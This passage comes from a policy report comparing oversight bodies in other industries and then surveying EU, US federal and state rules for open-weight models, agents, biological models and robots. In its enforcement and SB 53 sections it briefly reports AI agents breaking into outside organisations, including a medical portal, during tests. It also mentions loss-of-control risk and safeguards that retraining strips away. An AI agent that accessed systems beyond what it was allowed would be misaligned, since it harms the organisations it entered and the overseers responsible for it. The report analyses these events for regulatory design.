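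Random checks are less likely to catch an overseer with few clients. Suppose an overseer falsifies every report, the authority repeats the tests behind 20% of reports, and a repeat always exposes a false one. An overseer with 15 clients, the yearly maximum for one audit team in Gujarat, has a 96% chance of being caught. With four clients, the chance is 59%. To raise that to 96%, the authority would have to repeat more than half of the tests.

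The trial provides evidence about the choice of body, particularly who should appoint and pay it. The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial does not show which mattered most, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. The trial also took place where a bad report could have serious consequences. In the year before it began, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

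The Gujarat result is harder to apply to AI because two competent laboratories could honestly disagree about how much a biological model would help an attacker, whereas pollution auditors can use the same instrument at the same chimney. Random assignment also requires several auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but a niche with only one overseer would have nobody else to assign.

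### Car inspectors with and without rivals

A single overseer also has an advantage, according to *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), a study of vehicle inspections in Chile. Private companies carry out the inspections, and the transport ministry uses public tenders to decide how many companies serve each local market. The study analysed more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, including those in 13 markets where the ministry brought in extra companies.

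When a rival inspection company opened, an older vehicle's chance of passing at the existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so inspectors failed half as many polluting cars. Pass rates started rising at least two quarters before the rival opened, which suggests that companies were building a reputation for leniency.

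Air pollution in these markets then rose by about 20%. Some of that increase may have other causes, since the ministry mainly added companies where the number of vehicles was growing. But growing traffic wouldn't explain why the same vehicles became more likely to pass. Barahona and colleagues found no effect on road accidents, possibly because drivers have their own reasons to repair faulty brakes.

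Most of the damage came when a monopoly gained its first competitor, and further competitors made less difference. This may explain why American studies found much smaller effects. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities and found that facilities with more competitors passed more cars. Barahona and colleagues put the increase in the pass rate at less than 0.1 percentage points for each extra competitor nearby. They argue that these markets were already so competitive that one more rival had little effect. They also found almost no effect when they applied the same method to Santiago, which has many inspection companies.

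Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend that companies compete for the exclusive right to serve a market. Where that is politically impossible, they would assign each driver to a station and make switching costly. Competition had not noticeably improved the service, apart from shorter inspections, which may just have been less thorough.

This is a better argument for a niche with one overseer than any Ball offers. If the licensing authority appointed a single organisation to oversee biological models for a fixed term, that organisation would not have to compete for clients with a laxer rival. The authority could hold a new competition when the term ended.

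The advantage would be smaller under Ball's voluntary scheme. Chilean drivers must have their vehicles inspected, but an AI developer that disliked a strict monopoly could do without the safe harbour. The study also offers little evidence on Ball's main hope for competition, that overseers will invent better ways of testing, because Chilean inspectors follow a standard procedure and overseers of AI would still be working one out.

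### A third credit rating agency

Rating agencies use more judgement than car inspectors, and the companies whose bonds they rate usually pay them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market until Fitch gained a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the older agencies' ratings became higher, corresponded less closely to the yields investors demanded, and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

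However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This makes the rating agencies a weaker example of a race to the bottom than critics of private oversight often suppose.

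*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Standard & Poor's and Moody's gave government bonds higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Tighter regulation of the agencies weakened their tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

These studies concern the number of oversight bodies and do not address whether they should specialise. They suggest that a new specialist could affect existing general overseers, since an agent startup could threaten to move to it. A licensing authority would also find it harder to notice inflated AI certificates, because it could not check them against thousands of later defaults.

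### State and federal bank supervisors

Government supervisors can also differ in strictness when they apply the same rules. State and federal supervisors take turns examining certain American banks at intervals fixed by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how the two rated the same bank.

Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by raising them more often. Banks were more likely to get into severe trouble later where state supervisors were relatively lenient, so federal supervisors were probably not just being too harsh. Lucca worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the federal system that the comparison favoured, but the fixed rotation makes the result hard to dismiss as bias.

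Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each supervisor cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and funding. They found no sign that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

The study is direct evidence on whether it matters which body applies a rule. If several overseers applied one standard to finished AI agents, the same agent might pass with one and fail with another. An overseer dedicated to open-weight models might also worry about the health of the open-weight sector, much as state supervisors seem to have worried about local jobs. But state supervisors specialise by place, and state and federal supervisors both oversee ordinary banks, so the study cannot show whether expertise in one type of product makes an overseer better.

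Rotation might be useful in AI oversight. A licensing authority could have a specialist and a general overseer examine the same developer in alternate years. After a few years, it would have a comparison of their findings, which the current debate lacks.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was a specialised American regulator that oversaw savings banks, known as thrifts, from 1989 until 2011. It depended on fees from those banks, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its type of licence. Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, moved to the OTS in 2007.

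Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, provided between 12% and 15% of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It failed in September 2008. A US Senate investigation later found that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in the previous five years, but that the agency had not forced the bank to correct them. In 2010, Congress passed a law that abolished the OTS and gave its work to more general banking regulators.

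The examiners evidently knew enough about thrifts to find the problems, but the agency lacked the will to act on them. Its dependence on the bank's fees is a plausible reason. An AI overseer with seven or eight clients of equal size would depend on each of them about as much as the agency depended on the bank.

A general regulator might not have done better, since large banks under other American regulators also failed or needed rescue in 2008. But unlike those regulators, the OTS depended for its own survival on one type of bank licence remaining attractive. Macey had warned of this kind of dependence in single-industry agencies.

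### Medical-device certifiers after the PIP scandal

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices and machines. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and repeatedly visited its factory, but it announced the visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. French authorities stopped sales in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

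The European Union tightened its rules in 2013, and again with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now inspect manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Experts from the European Commission and other countries join national authorities in assessing the notified bodies. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, but it still chooses and pays the one it uses.

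The scandal's main lesson for AI is that an overseer should test the product customers receive, because a developer could prepare a safer version for the test. For a closed model, the overseer would therefore need a way to check the public service unannounced.

Medical device regulation also shows how to use specialists without giving each its own rulebook. National authorities approve each notified body for particular types of device, but all notified bodies apply the same regulation. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose licensing AI overseers for defined categories of work.

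But stricter approval caused shortages. When the new regulation took effect, only about 20 notified bodies had approval under it, fewer than half as many as before. Manufacturers faced long waits, and in 2023 the EU gave them several more years to comply. A small AI segment could likewise end up with no approved specialist, and it would then go without oversight unless general overseers could cover it until one was approved.

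### Eight regulators for lawyers

Legal services in England and Wales come closest to the system of niches that Ball imagines. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, eight regulators each oversee a different branch of the profession. The Legal Services Board (LSB), a public body, supervises these regulators much as Ball's licensing authority would supervise private overseers. The table shows the LSB's 2025 grades for their leadership, approach to regulation and operations, as Legal Futures reported in *SRA and BSB in the dock over inadequate performance*. Red means serious concerns, amber means a need for improvement, and green is the best grade.

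| Regulator | Whom it mainly oversees | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) | Solicitors and their firms | One red |
| Bar Standards Board | Barristers | Two reds |
| Council for Licensed Conveyancers | Property lawyers | No reds |
| CILEx Regulation | Legal executives | No reds |
| Faculty Office | Notaries | No reds |
| Intellectual Property Regulation Board | Patent and trade mark attorneys | Two greens, one amber |
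| Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales | Accountants who do probate work | Two greens, one amber |
| Costs Lawyer Standards Board | Specialists in legal costs | Three greens |

The two regulators with red grades are the largest. Together they oversee more than 90% of legal professionals, according to the Legal Services Board's *Major legal regulators fall short in latest performance assessment*. The smallest regulator, the Costs Lawyer Standards Board, had the best grades in an earlier assessment against five standards, which Legal Futures covered in *BSB performance in the red as LSB raises SRA enforcement concerns*.

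Small, specialised bodies seem to do better in these grades, but a lighter workload is a more likely explanation than specialism. A body that oversees a small group of costs lawyers has far fewer firms and complaints to deal with. The Bar Standards Board is also a specialist, and it had the worst grades of all. The comparison covers only eight regulators, and an official review has since criticised the LSB's own work.

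### What went wrong at the largest regulator

The worst recent failures happened under the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The Legal Services Consumer Panel's *A Regulatory Framework for the Future* (2026) describes two of them. The panel speaks for clients and has argued since 2013 that the system is too fragmented.

The law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in October 2023 with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. An independent review found that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had missed clear warnings and had not verified the balances of client accounts. When the SRA discovered a shortfall in July 2023, it acted against three people but left the firm open. Another £36 million disappeared before the SRA closed it.

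SSB, another law firm, entered administration in January 2024 with debts of more than £200 million. The SRA had received over 100 reports about the firm since 2019, but nobody put them together in time. The regulator wrongly treated many of them as complaints about poor service and referred the people who made them to the Legal Ombudsman, which handles such complaints.

The panel's claim that fragmentation caused both failures is only partly convincing. A single regulator was responsible for Axiom Ince, and the independent review concluded that it already had the money, staff and powers to act. Merging it with seven much smaller bodies would not obviously have changed its decision. In SSB's case, the harmful division was between two kinds of complaint and had little to do with the branches of the profession. AI overseers could make the same mistake if one body received reports of accidents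 and another reports of misuse.

### Questions that fell between regulators

The case against separate bodies is stronger where a problem affected several branches at once. In September 2025, the High Court ruled in *Mazur* that people without authorisation could not conduct litigation, even under a lawyer's supervision. Many firms had relied on such staff for years. The Court of Appeal largely restored the old practice in March 2026, but in the meantime the eight regulators had issued eight sets of guidance. *LSB marks Mazur homework* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that the LSB found the guidance was not always precise and that more cooperation might have made it more consistent.

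AI overseers would face similar questions. If a startup retrained an open-weight model and built an agent on it, the separate bodies overseeing agents and open-weight models might disagree about how much retraining required a new safety test. They would then apply the same general rule on modification differently until a court or the licensing authority settled the question.

Separate regulators have also struggled to build shared services. In 2016, the competition authority recommended a single online service where people could check a lawyer's regulatory status. Ten years later, two tools had reached public testing, using data from eight separate systems. Separate AI bodies could have the same trouble building a common register of agents or a database of incidents.

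Clients' protection also depends on which kind of lawyer they hire. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's compensation fund can pay up to £2 million when a solicitor steals a client's money, while other legal regulators offer less or have no fund. Similarly, separate AI regulators could leave victims of similar accidents with different protection unless legislators set common terms for compensation.

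The panel says smaller regulators also lack the money for proper research into what clients need. Small AI overseers would have the same trouble covering fixed costs like this.

### A regulator that advertised for firms

Some law firms can choose between regulators. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers has publicly invited firms to switch to it, emphasising its "supportive" approach. The consumer panel regards this as the kind of competition that lowers standards.

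The council's record gives some reason for concern. The council reviewed 12 of the practices it regulated after a BBC investigation into estate agents who steered house buyers towards particular conveyancers. All 12 had arrangements to pay for referrals or receive them through other businesses, and the council acknowledged a possible "blind spot" in its supervision. But nobody has shown that it ignored these arrangements to attract firms, and it may just not have looked for them.

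Whether firms can choose their regulator is separate from whether regulators specialise. Legislators could create a specialised body and require every firm in its segment to use it, so it would not need to advertise. They could also let firms choose among several general bodies, which would create the same pressure towards leniency without any specialisation.

### Proposals to merge the legal regulators

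In 2016, the Legal Services Board, the oversight body, proposed replacing all the existing regulators, including itself, with one body that would regulate legal activities according to their risk (New Law Journal, *Single regulator would focus on “activity not job title”*, 2016). In 2020, the competition authority called for "wholesale reform" of the Legal Services Act 2007, according to the Law Gazette.

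The latest official review, the Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), concluded that the LSB had "lost its way". Its lead reviewer, Richard Lloyd, noted support for having fewer regulators but could not recommend a merger because the structure of the system was outside his remit. He called for a wider review to produce a new framework by 2029. The government has since planned such a review, but the Bar Council, which represents barristers, opposes a single regulator (Rose, 2026, *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation*). A committee of MPs also supports major reform (Rose, 2026, *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform*).

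The consumer panel's plan would create one regulator with specialist divisions and expert panels, and define its remit by risk rather than by a lawyer's title. A general AI overseer could have the same structure.

So far, the legal case mostly shows the drawbacks of dividing oversight, since nobody has tried a merged regulator for the same profession. The panel cites the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, as a model of a large single regulator. But an independent review in 2020 found that the FCA had not properly supervised London Capital & Finance, an investment firm whose collapse hurt thousands of savers.

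Lawyers' regulators grew out of professional bodies that had existed for decades or centuries, and merging them now requires an Act of Parliament and years of work. Legislators designing AI oversight, by contrast, could start with one body and split off a segment later if its needs proved different enough. Starting with several bodies and merging them later would probably be harder, because each body's staff and clients would have an interest in keeping it.

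### One supervisor for money laundering

In Britain, 22 professional bodies check that lawyers and accountants take the required steps to avoid helping criminals hide money. The government has decided to stop using these specialised bodies for this task. A public office has overseen them since 2018, but Spotlight on Corruption's *A super vision?* reports that in September 2024 the office was "still not seeing the consistent, effective improvement we need".

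HM Treasury's *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025) announced that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would take over this supervision. The Treasury expects that a single supervisor for about 60,000 firms will concentrate on the riskiest, whatever their profession. It also expects the FCA to develop expertise in each sector, including an understanding of the confidentiality of legal advice. The government confirmed in June 2026 that it would go ahead with legislation, according to CILEx Regulation's *AML supervision change and FCA consultation* (2026).

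Responses to the Treasury's consultation largely followed respondents' interests. Lawyers and accountants mostly wanted to strengthen the existing bodies, while financial firms, public bodies and campaigners generally preferred a single supervisor. The objections to a single supervisor still have some merit. Tax Adviser's *Money laundering* reports professional bodies' warnings that the change would require heavy investment and replace supervisors who understand the work commercially. Many firms will also have two regulators, because their professional bodies will continue to oversee the rest of their work.

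This reform divides oversight by type of harm and puts firms from different industries under one supervisor, much as a single biosecurity body could test both Evo 2 and general chatbots. The FCA has not started this work, so it is too early to say whether it will catch more than the 22 specialists did.

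## How general AI laws treat the four segments

A general law can set different duties for different segments without creating a separate body for each. The European Union's AI Act does this in several places. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois make fewer distinctions and cover a much smaller part of the market. All four laws rely heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

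### What the EU requires of model developers

The AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, who are those that put such a model on the EU market under their own name. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. That is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission, which enforces these duties, bases its decisions on the guidelines.

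The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest the label, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. This rule suits open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

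| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
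| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

### The open-source exemption

The exemption removes paperwork, on the theory that a model anyone can inspect is already fairly transparent. It does not cover every open-weight model, because the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A developer loses the exemption by limiting use to research, charging commercial users, or requiring a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have included such a user limit, so Llama models probably do not qualify. Developers may still impose reasonable safety restrictions, such as verifying who downloads the model.

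Under the EU AI Act, providers of open-source models with systemic risk have the same duties as providers of closed ones. Tse and colleagues wanted lower capability thresholds for open models, but the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations for both.

Much therefore depends on whether 10^25 operations is the right threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for the open-weight R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. R1 would probably keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it, although it came within a few points of OpenAI's deliberately altered gpt-oss in SecureBio's tests.

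The threshold may also catch too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act mentions the modification of general-purpose models but does not specify when a modifier takes on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier does so when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is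 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other.

A modifier that passes the test has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties in the last row of the table.

Few modifiers come close to a third. The European Commission admits this and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers the burden. (Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission's own. That is probably a slip, but a revision could have changed the test.)

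The one-third compute test is a poor measure of danger. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with only about 0.05% as much text as the original training used. For a model of fixed size, compute grows roughly in line with the amount of text, so an attacker could use 600 times as much text and still fall just short of a third. A small amount of training can also produce emergent misalignment.

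Under the guidelines, the Commission counts every later version a developer makes of its own model as the same model, and a developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it for as long as people use it. If OpenAI retrained such a model with 1% of the original compute, it would have to assess the result, but a startup that did the same to an open copy would have no duty as a model provider.

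The Commission shifts duties to those who make large modifications because the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how they will change the risk. This may imply that the original developer of an open model with systemic risk has some responsibility to anticipate smaller changes, as OpenAI did when it attacked gpt-oss before release. Nobody has to anticipate such changes for models below the systemic-risk level.

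### Whether biological models count

Evo 2 exceeds the compute threshold in the Commission's rough test but seems to fail the requirement on what a model generates. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters, so training it on 9 trillion base pairs took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, 20 times the threshold. But it generates DNA sequences, and the guidelines count text, computer code and speech as language without mentioning DNA.

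A model can still qualify in exceptional cases if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's examples suggest that a biological model would not, although a lawyer could argue that predicting mutations and designing genomes are distinct enough. The Commission excludes models that only simulate weather or physical systems, however much compute they used. It also set the 10^23 threshold higher than it first proposed, partly because non-commercial researchers had built several of the smaller models in its examples. Universities produce most biological models, and the Act separately exempts models that exist solely for scientific research.

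Most biological foundation models are therefore probably outside these rules. If Evo 2 is not a general-purpose model, the Commission also cannot designate it as posing systemic risk, however dangerous a later version becomes. The Act does cover general chatbots that help with biology, and the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance includes biological weapons among the risks they must assess. The EU thus oversees part of the biological danger by type of harm, but only in general-purpose models.

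### Agents and robots after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. It treats an agent as an "AI system", whose maker has duties in addition to those of the model's provider. Since 2 August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues could not document this practice for most leading agents. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These rules were delayed by an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the delay as the regulation's most significant change.

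These high-risk rules depend on what the agent is used for, which makes sense for an agent that screens job applicants. But they barely cover a general office agent that can delete a customer's files.

The amendments also settled who supervises agents. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models, supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities keep a role in areas such as policing and finance. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT Agent, while national authorities supervise HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models. A specialist overseer for agents would face the same awkward boundary, though here both products come under the same Act.

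Robots have the clearest special rule. The amendments moved the AI requirements for machines into machinery law, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes. The company that supplies a robot's language model keeps its duties as a model provider, because those duties apply even when someone builds the model into a product.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information, test a model, require safety measures and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, though it prefers to begin with informal talks.

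The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins by their agents. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

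The investigation has exposed a gap that particularly affects agents. Lawyers told the press that the Act's research exemption may cover testing, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion fits an unreleased research model well but is a weaker defence for a model already on sale. The Commission could also reply that, under its guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its main training.

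Staffing may limit oversight more than the law does. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 people. They have to cover cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, for closed and open models from several countries.

### The American threshold for biological models

The United States once had a rule specifically for biological models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained very powerful models and to share their safety test results. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and none of the three state laws includes an equivalent.

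The order shows that lawmakers can write a special rule for one segment in a single clause. The rule required no new agency, because the Department of Commerce was to collect the reports for every kind of model. Evo 2's training compute was about 20 times the lower threshold but only about a fiftieth of the general one.

But 10^23 operations was still a crude cut-off. It would probably have missed a model trained with as little compute as AlphaFold 2, and it would have covered a very large model of harmless plant enzymes. Ranking tools by what they can do, as RAND's index does, would be more precise, but the order's threshold was much easier to apply because a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

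### Three state laws with one template

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. It applies to "frontier developers", who train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have more obligations.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. The law leaves the content of the plan largely to the developer. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the law sets no particular standards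 for the disclosures.

New York and Illinois have largely copied this design. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the other two laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
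|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | Closely follows California's |
| Revenue threshold for extra duties | $500 million | $500 million | Closely follows California's |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

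Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the penalties for the first two states, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives those for Illinois.

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" includes giving others a model to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. For both open and closed models, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere. This exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues.

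SB 53 covers agents only through the harms they might cause. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 may go further than the EU Act in one respect, because it requires large developers to assess risks from using their models internally. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, unless the agent had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

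Biological models are almost entirely outside the three laws. Evo 2 was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model must learn from a "broad data set" and be designed for generality, which hardly describes a model trained only on DNA. The laws also leave out robots, though they would cover a frontier model used to control one.

An earlier New York State Senate text used a broader definition that also covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model. In distillation, a developer trains a second, often smaller, model on the first one's outputs. The amended text drops this provision. It was the only one in the three laws designed to cover cheaper models that gain dangerous abilities from a frontier model.

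### The laws compared

In the table, "covered" means that the general rules apply, and "silent" means that the law neither mentions the segment nor usually reaches it.

| | Open-weight models | Agents built on modified models | Biological foundation models | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Special rule: some are exempt from three duties, unless they have systemic risk | Covered as AI systems. Special rule for modifiers who use over a third of the original compute | Silent. Most probably do not count as general-purpose | Special rule: AI requirements come through machinery law |
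| US executive order (revoked) | Covered above 10^26 operations | Silent | Special rule: covered above 10^23 operations | Silent |
| California, New York and Illinois | Covered above 10^26 operations | Silent on the agent. The frontier model beneath it is covered | Silent | Silent |

### A retrained open model sold as an agent

Suppose a startup downloads an open-source model that its developer trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. The startup retrains it heavily by its own standards, with 5 × 10^22 operations, and unknowingly weakens its safeguards. It then sells the result in Europe and California as an agent that manages office email and files.

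**Under the EU Act**, the original developer needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The open-source exemption frees it from the other duties, including the documentation that would have described the model's weaknesses to the startup. The startup used less than 2% of the original compute for retraining, so it is not a model provider. It must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and a national authority supervises it. Nobody has to repeat the safety tests on the retrained model.

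If the startup cannot work out how much compute the original developer used, the limit falls to a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. The startup exceeds that limit, so it becomes a model provider. This could easily happen with open models, since some developers publish the weights but not the amount of training data. Even then, the startup would only have to meet the documentation and copyright duties for its changes, and would not have to test for systemic risk.

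**Under SB 53**, neither company owes anything. The original training and the retraining together come to about 3% of the threshold.

If the original developer had instead used 2 × 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million a year, it would have full duties under both laws. The startup's position in California would be less certain. The compute total for a modified model includes the original training, so the startup's agent would run on a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", and the startup itself used very little, so the law probably does not cover it. The Illinois General Assembly's text lacks that phrase, which leaves slightly more room to argue that the startup is covered.

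Even if the startup were a frontier developer, its low revenue would exempt it from the duty to manage catastrophic risk. It would still have to publish a brief report and disclose serious incidents. The original developer would also have to report any incident it discovered, but it might never learn of one involving a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

### Better triggers in a general law

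The EU AI Act tailors its rules to open-source models without creating a separate body to oversee them. A dedicated body would have had to make much the same distinctions.

The gaps come mainly from using compute to decide who has duties. Compute gives some indication of a model's general ability, but much less of how a small amount of retraining has changed it or whether it can design a virus. Creating separate regulators for agents or biological models would not fix this, because the law would still have to define which companies each one covered. If the law used the one-third test, an agent regulator would have almost no companies to oversee.

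Legislators could add other triggers to a general law. The law could require any company that sells a retrained model to repeat a standard set of safety tests, however little compute the retraining used. Limiting this to commercial products would spare hobbyists but miss people who deliberately publish models without safeguards. For biological models, an agency could keep a list of worrying capabilities or types of training data, with a compute threshold only as a backstop. The agency would need advice from biologists to maintain the list, but it could get this from outside experts.

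The power to correct mistakes matters at least as much as the initial choice of trigger. The Commission can adjust the EU's 10^25 threshold and add other measures of capability without a new Act, although it has been slow to use that power. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

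## Laws that license private AI verifiers

The general AI laws mostly set requirements for developers and specify little about who should check compliance. Several American legislatures have since taken up that problem, using the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that Fathom promotes. Ball's niches have had little success in those legislatures. An early version of a Californian bill provided for them, but the signed law does not.

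Virginia acted first, in April 2026, but only ordered a study. Connecticut set up a pilot with up to five verifiers. If the state picks both specialists and generalists, the pilot could allow a comparison between them, which research on other industries mostly lacks. California now has a full law, but it will be some time before anyone can use it.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an organisation can become an independent verification organisation (IVO) and how it can lose that status.

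Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. This is close to what Ball wanted, since overseers could compete by designing better tests. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Developers therefore can't agree to pay more for a favourable result, although they can still choose the IVO they expect to be most lenient.

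Nobody has to hire an IVO, and hiring one brings no immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a judge or jury can consider it and still find against the developer.

Even this modest benefit is uncertain, because it applies to audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter". The agency must consult working groups about which standards to identify, but each IVO can propose its own methods. A court may have to decide whether an audit based on those methods qualifies.

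Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, at the same time. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. A version of the bill on CalMatters gives the state until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, a year after the deadline for the IVO rules.

SB 813 leaves room for specialist verifiers but does not reserve any type of AI for them. A company that tests only robots could apply with methods designed for robots, but robot makers could still hire a general auditor or none at all.

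A biology laboratory might have more trouble registering as an IVO. The law defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California's frontier law does not cover most biological models, so there may be few such controls to check. Another clause, probably meant to include such laboratories, lets an IVO register without carrying out compliance audits. The agency could clarify this when it writes its rules.

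### How the safe harbour disappeared

The bill originally offered developers much more, but successive versions reduced the offer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the legislature's analyses summarise these versions.

| Version | Who would approve the verifiers | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
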